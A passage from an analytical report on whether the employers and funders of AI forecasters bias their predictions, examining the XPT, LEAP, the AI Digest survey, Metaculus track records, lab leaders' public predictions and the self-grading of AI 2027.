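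This estimate depends on people knowing in advance what would change their minds, and they may not. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Several questions resolving the same way could also change participants' views more than one question would alone, but participants estimated each crux separately, so nobody knows how large the combined effect would be.

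Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and the wider effective altruism community referred the experts in the concerned group. Members of that group gave estimates more than a hundred times higher than the sceptics did. This difference is not a direct test of whether safety money raises risk estimates, because the organisers wanted two groups that disagreed and filled one with people who thought the risk was high and the other with people who thought it was low.

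Recruiting the groups this way would produce a gap in their estimates even if funding had no effect on what anyone believes. If the organisers ask a safety funder's staff to suggest people who are worried about AI, and then look among superforecasters for people who aren't, the first group will have more ties to the funder and much higher estimates. The same gap would appear if funding had a large effect, so the comparison can't show whether funding affects beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the project's anonymised data and code, but no re-analysis can correct for how it recruited the groups.

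Participants in both groups said it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers' reasoning and would take a change of view as a sign of surprising news. The other possibility is that people defer to their social circle. Either way, a person's colleagues could influence her forecast even if her salary didn't. A test for bias therefore has to recruit people by employer or funder, without regard to their views, before asking for their forecasts.

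## Expert panels and surveys of AI progress

LEAP comes closer than the XPT did to a test of forecasts by employer and funder. The Forecasting Research Institute invited people by occupation rather than opinion, and recorded which of them worked for a leading AI lab and which had ties to effective altruism. Few of LEAP's questions have resolved, but the gap between the groups' directional errors can already be calculated from their forecasts, because all groups will be scored against the same outcomes.

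### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues sort their 339 experts into four categories, none of which matches an affiliation group exactly.

| Category | Experts | Nearest affiliation group | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | Academic | 41 professors and 35 other researchers, some of them outside universities |
| Economics | 68 | Academic | 54 professors and 14 others |
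| Industry | 76 | Lab | 20 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 56 others |
| Policy | 119 | Philanthropic | Staff of think tanks and campaign groups with many different funders |

"Industry" covers much more than AI labs. The institute looked for people credited on leading models, but it also invited technical staff from well-funded companies such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Anduril, which makes weapons. A Waymo engineer may have reasons to be optimistic about driverless cars but gains little if language models get better at mathematics.

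The policy category groups together people with different funders. It includes staff from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, from the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, and from large general think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Opposite leanings could cancel out in the category average, as they could among the XPT's experts.

Two other labels are more useful for scoring by employer and funder. The institute marks people who work for a top lab, meaning one of the ten labs behind the 20 models that took the most computing power to train. It also marks people with effective altruism ties. The rule for this second label counts self-description, research topic, and any past or present funding ties of the expert or her employer, because Murphy and colleagues wanted an upper bound. Read literally, it covers both a lab engineer whose employer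 once took a grant from an effective altruist donor and a professor who studies AI safety with government money. A researcher testing the effect of funding would have to code funding ties separately.

The people who agreed to take part weren't typical of those invited. Lab staff made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents to the first survey, while people with effective altruism ties made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. People with those ties were therefore about 4.5 times as likely to respond as lab staff. People invited from industry were also less likely to take part (57 of 1,640, or 3.5%) than those invited from policy organisations (96 of 881, or 10.9%).

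If the 8% holds for the whole panel, the panel includes about 27 people from top labs. Murphy and colleagues report that several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so some of those from top labs may not answer the questions they know most about.

### Reweighting the answers

Murphy and colleagues correct for the uneven response with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Everyone starts with the same weight. The analyst raises the weights of lab staff until their share of the total weight matches their share of the people invited, then lowers the weights of people with effective altruism ties in the same way. Because some people belong to both groups, the second adjustment changes the result of the first, so the analyst repeats both steps until every share is close to its target. The institute also adjusts for age, gender, education, experience and continent,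 and gives each of the four categories a quarter of the total weight.

In the first survey, this raised the lab share from 8% to 16% and cut the share with effective altruism ties from 28% to 12%. Across the expert forecasts in each of the first three surveys, the median change was zero and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. Murphy and colleagues conclude that their headline results don't depend on who chose to respond.

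Reweighting is a weak test of whether lab staff and people with effective altruism ties forecast like everyone else. Suppose people with effective altruism ties gave forecasts half a standard deviation higher than other experts did, a substantial difference. Cutting their share by 16 percentage points would lower the average by only 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 standard deviations. If lab staff's forecasts were higher by the same amount, doubling their share would raise the average by 0.04 and undo half of that change. The median might not move at all, because many people answer in round numbers.

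Reweighting also can't correct for differences between the lab employees who joined and those who declined. If the ones who joined are more cautious than their colleagues, counting each of them twice makes the panel's average a less accurate measure of expert opinion.

### Few differences between the categories

Murphy and colleagues tested whether forecasters in any of the four categories expected faster progress than those in another. They used 14 questions whose answers clearly indicated faster or slower progress. Most asked about several dates or percentiles, which gave 68 forecasts. They compared all six pairs of categories on each forecast, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%). Murphy and colleagues consider this close to the 5% expected by chance, and say it casts doubt on the popular ideas that economists are sceptical about AI and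 that AI company staff are especially optimistic.

The 408 tests are far from independent. Someone with a high median forecast usually has a high 75th percentile too, and an unusual group of economists would affect three of the six pairs at once. If the tests were independent, chance would usually produce between 12 and 29 such results, so 32 would be surprisingly high. Because they are not, the 32 results could come from chance alone or from a few small but real differences.

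Most of these questions won't resolve for years, but we already know that the four categories' leans on them won't differ hugely, because the outcome cancels when one group's lean is subtracted from another's.

Moderate differences could still have gone undetected because the groups are small. With 76 computer scientists and 76 people from industry, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. The panel's median forecast of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%, with a spread between experts of about 15 percentage points, so a gap of that size is about 7 points. If people from industry expected 23% and computer scientists expected 18%, the test would miss the difference nearly half the time.

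A difference confined to lab staff would be even harder to find in the industry average. Suppose the 27 or so people at top labs all belong to the industry category and forecast 10 points more than everyone else on this question. They would raise the industry average by only 27/76 × 10, or about 3.6 points, and comparing that average with the computer scientists' would detect the difference about 30% of the time. Comparing the 27 directly with the other 312 experts would detect it about 90% of the time. The institute already has the labels needed for this direct comparison.

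All 14 questions are about progress, adoption or impact, where lab staff and safety groups have incentives to forecast in the same direction. Questions about harm should distinguish the two groups better, but the first three surveys had almost none. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's ninth survey covered global catastrophes, rising authoritarianism and cybercrime. Once some short-run questions of that kind resolve, they will probably provide better evidence about funders' influence than the 408 comparisons do.

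LEAP does find differences between its experts and other people. The public predicted less progress than experts did in 71% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters predicted less than experts in 26% and more in only 4%. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and the median member of the public 12%. At least one of these groups will be far off. As far as these tests can show, whether someone is an AI expert affects their forecast more than what kind of expert they are.

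Murphy and colleagues go too far in presenting LEAP as a view of AI free of the financial incentives that may distort lab leaders' public statements, since people at top labs have about 16% of the weight in the first survey's results. But a private survey with accuracy prizes offers different incentives from a press interview. If lab staff on the panel forecast much like professors while their bosses predict superhuman AI within a few years, the bosses' optimism may come partly from having to speak for the company. Alternatively, the most optimistic lab staff may have been too busy to fill in the survey.

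### The LEAP questions with outcomes

The earliest deadline, 1 January 2026, was for the question on the FrontierMath benchmark. The best score had risen from 19% when the institute wrote the question to 29% in August 2025, and it reached 40.7% by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI. One of the more optimistic panelists had noted that the record was rising by about five points every couple of months and expected it to speed up. Even a steady pace would have taken the score to about 40%. Panelists with low forecasts often argued that the fastest progress was already over.

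In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, at least 19 percentage points above the median expert's forecast.

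The experts were clearly too low, but the miss is less dramatic than it sounds, at about three problems. A reader's comment under the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the median forecast amounts to about two. The best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, so together they had already solved three. The forecast was also for the highest score by any model, so one model's lucky run can determine the result.

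In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 80% time horizon measured by METR. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

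The public's median was therefore already too low with more than seven months left, and the other two medians were close to being exceeded. The survey didn't close until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen METR's result before responding. Anyone comparing the forecasts by employer would need to know which respondents had seen it.

The institute's summaries give these results for experts as a whole. Murphy and colleagues say they will compare the accuracy of the different kinds of expert as questions resolve, and they expect much more precise results from the questions that resolve in 2027 and 2030. Until then, LiveCodeBench can't show much about any group's judgement, because nearly everyone's forecasts were too low and whichever group gave the highest ones did best.

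### A question about the panel's own opinion

One of LEAP's best-known figures, 23%, is hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues first reported it as the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that this is different from asking how likely rapid progress is, and that many respondents probably misread the question because it was long and complicated.

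The two questions can have very different answers. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she is sure that progress won't be rapid. Someone who thinks there's a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will, should also answer 23%. The institute changed the wording of its report after the criticism, but maintains that the problem doesn't affect its main findings.

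The question is also a problem for comparing employers, because a lab engineer who expects rapid progress may give a low number if she thinks the professors on the panel will refuse to admit it. Her answer would then reflect her opinion of professors as well as of AI. It would be safer to leave this question out of any measure of directional error.

### How the panel changed its mind

LEAP repeats some questions, which makes it possible to look for bias in forecasts that won't resolve for decades. People with unbiased beliefs shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise them. If a forecaster knows that she'll be more impressed by AI next year, she should raise her forecast now. A group that revises upwards year after year therefore probably started too low.

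The institute has repeated one such question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Answers use a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

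The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half in nine months. The superforecasters may have underestimated AI by more and then corrected more of their error. But one upward revision could also be a reasonable response to one surprising year, and distinguishing these explanations would take several more rounds. The same calculation for lab staff and people with effective altruism ties would show whether either group's long-run forecasts keep moving in one direction.

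Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on at least one question, which reverses the usual order. The median superforecaster expects AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert expects it in 2030. In the XPT, experts had predicted faster progress than superforecasters on every AI benchmark that resolved. The group that predicts faster progress in one year may not do so in later years, even when the groups are chosen in much the same way.

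### The AI Digest survey

Respondents to the 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, were much more alike than LEAP's experts, who come from many backgrounds. AI Digest recruited most of its 421 respondents through its posts on X and its newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

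Epoch AI didn't break these forecasts down by employer or funder, so they don't represent an affiliation group. But the respondents' beliefs resemble those of many people funded by AI safety donors. If such beliefs distort short-run forecasts, the respondents should have overestimated both progress and harm.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
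|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

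The median forecast was too low on five of the six measures of progress, although it was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. People who expected human-level AI within a few years didn't overestimate progress in 2025. This doesn't rule out a tendency to overestimate, because 2025 may have been a fast year.

Revenue forecasts had the largest error, partly because of an outdated figure in the survey rather than respondents' beliefs about AI. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in one year, when many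 respondents had expected it to double or triple.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The ranges contained the outcome 87.0% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but only 57.7% of the time on revenue. The average over all seven questions was about 77%, close to the 80% target.

A single row of the table can't show whether people were overconfident. If everyone gave the same perfectly calibrated range, every range would miss the outcome on one question in five and contain it on the rest. The 57.7% for revenue comes from 111 ranges but only one outcome. The people who gave ranges may also be unusual, since at most about 40% of those who answered each question gave a valid one. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the 85.8% may be based on the earlier figure.

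### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated each of four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
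| Models acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |

The average Brier score on the three resolved questions was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The directional error was −0.48, so a group unusually worried about AI underestimated risk as OpenAI defines it. If the forecast probabilities had been correct and the outcomes independent, there would still have been a 12% chance of all three questions resolving "yes". Since all three depended on one company's models and judgement, the result is only weak evidence that worry doesn't inflate short-run forecasts of harm.

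These questions may not measure harm, either. A higher rating means OpenAI thinks its model could help someone do damage, not that anyone has. Some respondents also gave low forecasts because they thought OpenAI would avoid reporting bad news. A lab employee and a critic of the labs could therefore agree about what a model can do but give different forecasts because they disagree about whether OpenAI would admit it.

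Respondents made a more straightforward mistake about biological weapons. Many correctly thought that models wouldn't invent new kinds of threat. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also included giving useful help to people with only basic training, and respondents didn't expect models to do that within a year.

The forecasters overestimated public alarm. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share, and a few people forecast more than 5%. In the XPT, too, those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into the 2% median, because many people seem to have picked a small round number.

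### Short and long timelines

Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

People with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people with long timelines, which would have helped them on Cybench and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. With slightly more progress that year, they would probably have scored better than the other group, and with less progress they would have fallen further behind. The p-value also treats the respondents as the sample, but the scores depended on only five outcomes, all from the same year.

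The timing of people's answers also mattered. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

### The AI Futures Project's staff

The AI Futures Project names three of its staff who took part in this survey: Jonas Vollmer (10th out of 413), Thomas Larsen (16th) and Daniel Kokotajlo (41st). Their rankings are the closest thing in the survey to a comparison by employer. The group is known for predicting very rapid AI progress, and its staff could choose whether to appear by name. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3, when forecasting was harder.

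If staff had no special skill, the chance that three people who had agreed in advance to be named would all finish in the top tenth would be about one in a thousand. But if ten staff had taken part and only the best three had chosen to be named after seeing their results, the chance would be about 7%.

The survey also had a possible conflict of interest. Eli Lifland, a colleague of the three named staff, decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. He kept his own forecasts anonymous for that reason, but his colleagues still competed under his rules. Nothing suggests that he favoured them, but the ranks would be easier to rely on if someone outside the organisation had made those decisions.

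Even if we accept the ranks as accurate, they only measure skill compared with a crowd that mostly shared the group's outlook, so they don't show how staff would have done against lab engineers or professors.

Relative to other forecasters, Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. Each had expected too much progress on his worst question. But the RE-Bench question resolved on the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. According to Epoch AI's analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. A higher score would have made Larsen's and Kokotajlo's errors smaller.

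The named staff did particularly well on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than most respondents expected. They didn't exaggerate how quickly the public would become alarmed, although an organisation that warns about AI might be expected to. But one question and three people are too few to show whether working there biases anyone's forecasts.

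## Forecasting platforms and public predictions

Forecasting platforms were scoring AI questions years before LEAP existed. Metaculus lets anyone forecast events such as elections and epidemics, and combines the answers into a crowd forecast. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site, with deadlines between six months and more than six years away. Forecasters competed for prize money.

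### The crowd's record on AI progress

Open Philanthropy later published a staff member's analysis of the 69 questions that had a clear outcome by June 2023. Each question asked for a quantity, and the crowd's forecast was a probability distribution, so the analyst could check which percentile of the forecast the true value fell at. If the crowd was unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

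Across all 69 questions, the outcomes landed evenly. Splitting the questions by subject gave a different picture.

| Subject | Example | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on tests of text and image tasks | Too little progress |
| Computing power | Total capacity of the top 500 supercomputers | Too much progress |
| Publications | New papers in a branch of machine learning | Too much progress |
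| Economy | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too much progress, possibly by chance |

The errors cancelled out in the pooled result. They may mean that AI improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged behind, but the analyst doubted that all of these quantities measure AI progress. Most of the top supercomputers run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. A stricter valence rule would have excluded such questions from the directional comparison.

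The benchmark result has held up best. Participants in the XPT and LEAP also predicted lower scores than AI systems achieved. On economic questions, the direction of the error has since reversed, and the AI Futures Project describes the forecasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey as about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. The 2019 results are also less certain than they look, because the analyst's tests treat the outcomes as independent.

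The Metaculus crowd was badly overconfident on questions where its median forecast was too high. On such questions, the outcome should fall below a calibrated forecaster's 10th percentile one time in five. It fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more than half the time.

Open Philanthropy measured accuracy with a logarithmic score. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions about quantities on the site. If these are natural logarithms, the crowd typically gave the true value about twice the probability density that the zero-scoring forecast did, compared with nearly nine times for forecasts across the site.

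About 70% of the AI forecasts on Metaculus beat the know-nothing forecast. Even good forecasts can have a rate this low. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an equal-odds forecast only two times in three, because the unlikely totals still come up. Comparing the AI questions with the rest of the site is also a little unfair, since many AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes, which is unusual on Metaculus.

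### Earlier and later track records

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. He scored 41 yes/no questions, most of which asked whether some development would happen by a given date. He used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life to avoid counting forecasts made when the answer was already obvious.

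The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did, a directional error of +0.16. Dillon calculated that if the outcomes were independent, a crowd with correct probabilities would see 11 or fewer happen about 2.5% of the time, but he warned that the outcomes weren't independent. With a correlation of just 0.05 between them, the chance rises to about 12%.

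The crowd's overestimate of how many developments would happen did not show in its Brier score. The crowd scored 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities were correct, because its ability to tell likely developments from unlikely ones made up for the overestimate. A forecaster who knew that 27% of the developments would happen, and gave every question 27%, would have scored better, at 0.196.

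Dillon also looked at 16 questions about quantities. Progress was faster than the crowd's median forecast on eight and slower on the other eight, but only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the crowd's range, where about eight should have. Some of the surprises had little to do with AI. For example, Bitcoin mining pushed up the price of graphics chips, and nobody seemed to have tried to improve the record on some benchmarks.

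Looking only at Dillon's resolved date questions can mislead, because a question about a distant event can resolve soon only if the event comes early. Seven of the 41 questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected, which alone would suggest that the crowd was too cautious. When Dillon included the unresolved questions, he found that the crowd had thought five events at least 75% likely to have happened by then, but only two of them had.

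In 2023 Metaculus published an analysis of its AI questions, after a critic called its accuracy on yes/no questions "near chance". Metaculus objected that its Brier score of 0.207 is clearly better than the 0.25 expected from a coin flip. According to Open Philanthropy, the analysis covered 152 questions, and the crowd did better than chance but worse than on the site's other subjects. Metaculus had an obvious interest in the result, although its score is close to Dillon's.

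Most of the outcomes in Open Philanthropy's analysis date from before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so they are weak evidence of how people forecast now. Metaculus' recent scoring has focused on other comparisons. Its *FutureEval spring results* (2026) compares professional forecasters with AI bots on general questions, such as the price of petrol and the global temperature. The surveys in the previous section are a better source for recent AI questions.

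### What platforms know about their users

Nobody can divide these track records by employer. People can join Metaculus under a pseudonym without saying where they work. The analyses also score the crowd as a whole, so a bias among a few lab employees would barely show in the scores.

Open Philanthropy scored Metaculus' own aggregate forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records. If a group's bias had made its past forecasts less accurate, that group would already have less influence on the aggregate. Betting markets similarly obscure traders' employers, and some traders may have inside information.

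In late 2019 and early 2020, top forecasters and AI safety experts answered a separate series of questions on Metaculus, the closest the platform came to having a group of forecasters with a known affiliation. Open Philanthropy reports that their average score on the 11 resolved quantity questions was 1.766, much better than the 0.701 in the prize tournament. It found no bias in either direction on those questions or the 23 yes/no questions. But the two tournaments used different questions, and the analysis doesn't separate the safety experts from the other forecasters.

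With little effort, a platform could ask users for their employer and main funder in confidence and publish only group averages. Metaculus pays its professional forecasters, so it could start with them. The users who answered would still be a self-selected group, and lab employees who use pseudonyms to hide their forecasts from their bosses might not answer.

Pseudonyms are also useful for research on bias, because employees have less reason to please colleagues who can't identify their forecasts. If a platform knew its forecasters' employers but kept that information private, the forecasts could show whether lab staff lean towards predicting fast progress under these conditions.

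### Ten public predictions

When the head of a lab makes a prediction in public, everyone knows who employs him, but he seldom gives a probability. Picking examples from memory would favour the most embarrassing ones, so the table below follows a rule. It draws on three collections whose compilers have already graded the predictions:

- Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, gathers statements by both famous and anonymous people. The table includes every graded prediction about 2025 by someone with a well-known past or present tie to an AI lab, a safety charity or a university.
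- The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*. The table includes every item for which the text gives both a predicted and an actual figure.
- The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades forecasts from a yearly report led by Nathan Benaich, whose firm invests in AI start-ups. The table includes the only prediction in the latest round with a numerical threshold.

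| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False | Too fast |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast |
| Miles Brundage, formerly at OpenAI | AI capabilities that could cause "a very serious incident" | End of 2025 | Likely false | Too much harm |
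| Jessica Taylor, formerly at a safety charity | A word puzzle "that's easy for humans won't be solved" | End of 2025 | False | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| *AI 2027* | A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Four months too early |
| *AI 2027* | $18 billion yearly revenue rate at the leading company | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | $2 billion too low |
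| *AI 2027* | Rivals "3–9 months behind" the leading company | Late 2025 | 0–2 months | Lead too long |
| Gary Marcus, emeritus professor | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a set of tasks | End of 2025 | Correct | None |
| State of AI Report | A large retailer makes over 5% of online sales through AI agents, and advertising for agents reaches $5 billion | Autumn 2026 | Neither established | Too fast |

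Eight of the ten predictions are about the speed of progress or adoption. Five overestimated it, two underestimated it and one was correct. This is very weak evidence about employers, because three of the eight come from a single document and only one comes from an academic critic. The errors also can't be averaged, because they are measured in points, months and dollars.

Even a clearly failed forecast is hard to score without a stated probability. If Musk's "probably" meant 55%, his Brier score was 0.30, and if it meant 90%, his score was 0.81. Taylor's list contains one graded forecast with a stated probability. The AI engineer Aidan McLau gave a 0.6 chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are open problems in mathematics. None did, so his error was +0.6 and his Brier score was 0.36. He isn't in the table because his employer at the time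 is unclear.

Marcus's success is hard to interpret for the same reason. He and Brundage had drawn up the tasks for a bet about the end of 2027, so his prediction that AI wouldn't solve most of them two years early was cautious. Many people who expected fast progress might have agreed with him. We would need their probabilities as well as his to tell whether he was better informed than them.

Taylor marked Brundage's prediction "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it had come true. But Brundage had predicted dangerous capabilities, not a disaster. During 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their official ratings of how much their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A grader who trusted those ratings could reasonably mark the prediction correct, while one who wanted evidence from outside the companies would agree with Taylor.

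### One prediction with several verdicts

On 10 March 2025, Amodei was asked about jobs and said he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't say whose code he meant.

When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's reading of surveys isn't a reliable measurement, but the true figure would have to be more than twice Claude's estimate for the prediction to be right.

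*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), a post from the safety non-profit Redwood Research, interpreted the prediction more charitably by counting only Anthropic's code. Amodei had by then suggested that the prediction had come true there, but the post concluded that it hadn't.

Later figures were more favourable. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool, hadn't written any code himself for over two months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

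| Whose code | When | Share written by AI | Error of the 90% prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Autumn 2025 | About 40% | +50 points |
| Everyone's, counting only code in use | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% | +65 to +70 points |
| Anthropic's | Autumn 2025 | Below 90% | Above zero |
| Anthropic's | May 2026 | Over 80% | Under +10 points, but eight months after the deadline |
| Boris Cherny's | January 2026 | 100% | −10 points |

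The prediction looks too cautious only in the last row, which relies on one enthusiastic engineer who represents the profession poorly. On any sensible reading, therefore, Amodei seems to have expected too much progress. But the error ranges from a few points to 70, so the choice of reading matters if a researcher wants to average this error with other people's.

AI's share of code also overstates its share of useful work. METR (2026) suggests that AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. If AI writes 80% of the lines and needs exactly twice as many for each function, it has written about 67% of the functions. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, it would make the company's engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

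Amodei has judged his own record more generously. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the next decade, but almost any error in a six-month forecast would fall within it.

Another of Anthropic's predictions will be easier to score because an outside forecaster has defined it and given it a probability. Anthropic expects "powerful AI", roughly AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%.

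If "expect" means at least 50%, the lab's forecast is at least 44 percentage points higher than the safety researcher's. This is evidence against the idea that safety groups exaggerate progress as much as labs do, although it comes from only one researcher and one prediction.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman systems within about three years. The AI Futures Project has graded it by comparing actual progress with the scenario. At first the group judged that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

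The group got the 65% figure by averaging its results within categories and then across categories. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Although the group was grading its own predictions, it preferred the less flattering 65% because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which it thought deserved less weight.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later report by the same group, puts the pace at 70–90%, or about 75%. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the group dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so the badly missed SWE-bench score no longer counted. If ten predictions have an average pace of 65% and one of them has a pace of 20%, removing that one raises the average to 70% with no change in AI progress.

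An error in the original published graph also gave one measure two different scores. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. A strict grader would use the graph because readers saw it in 2025, while someone checking whether the model worked would use the trajectory.

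It's also unclear whether the scenario was a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In a comment under the post *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the authors describes the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed of progress, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. A pace of 65% counts against Kokotajlo's early median but is in line with what this author expected.

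The authors say their biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase, but AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year ago, so they now wonder whether another measure would have been better. They may be right, but forecasters tend to question a measure after it shows they were wrong, and an outside grader would have kept the original one. Staff from the same group did well on public concern in the AI Digest survey, so the scenario may not reflect what they all believed.

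### An investor's scorecard

The State of AI Report has published predictions every year since 2018 and graded them a year later. Nathan Benaich leads the report, and his investment firm profits when AI companies grow, which gives him a reason to expect rapid growth. The report has graded 69 predictions so far, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. In the latest round, two out of ten were hits.

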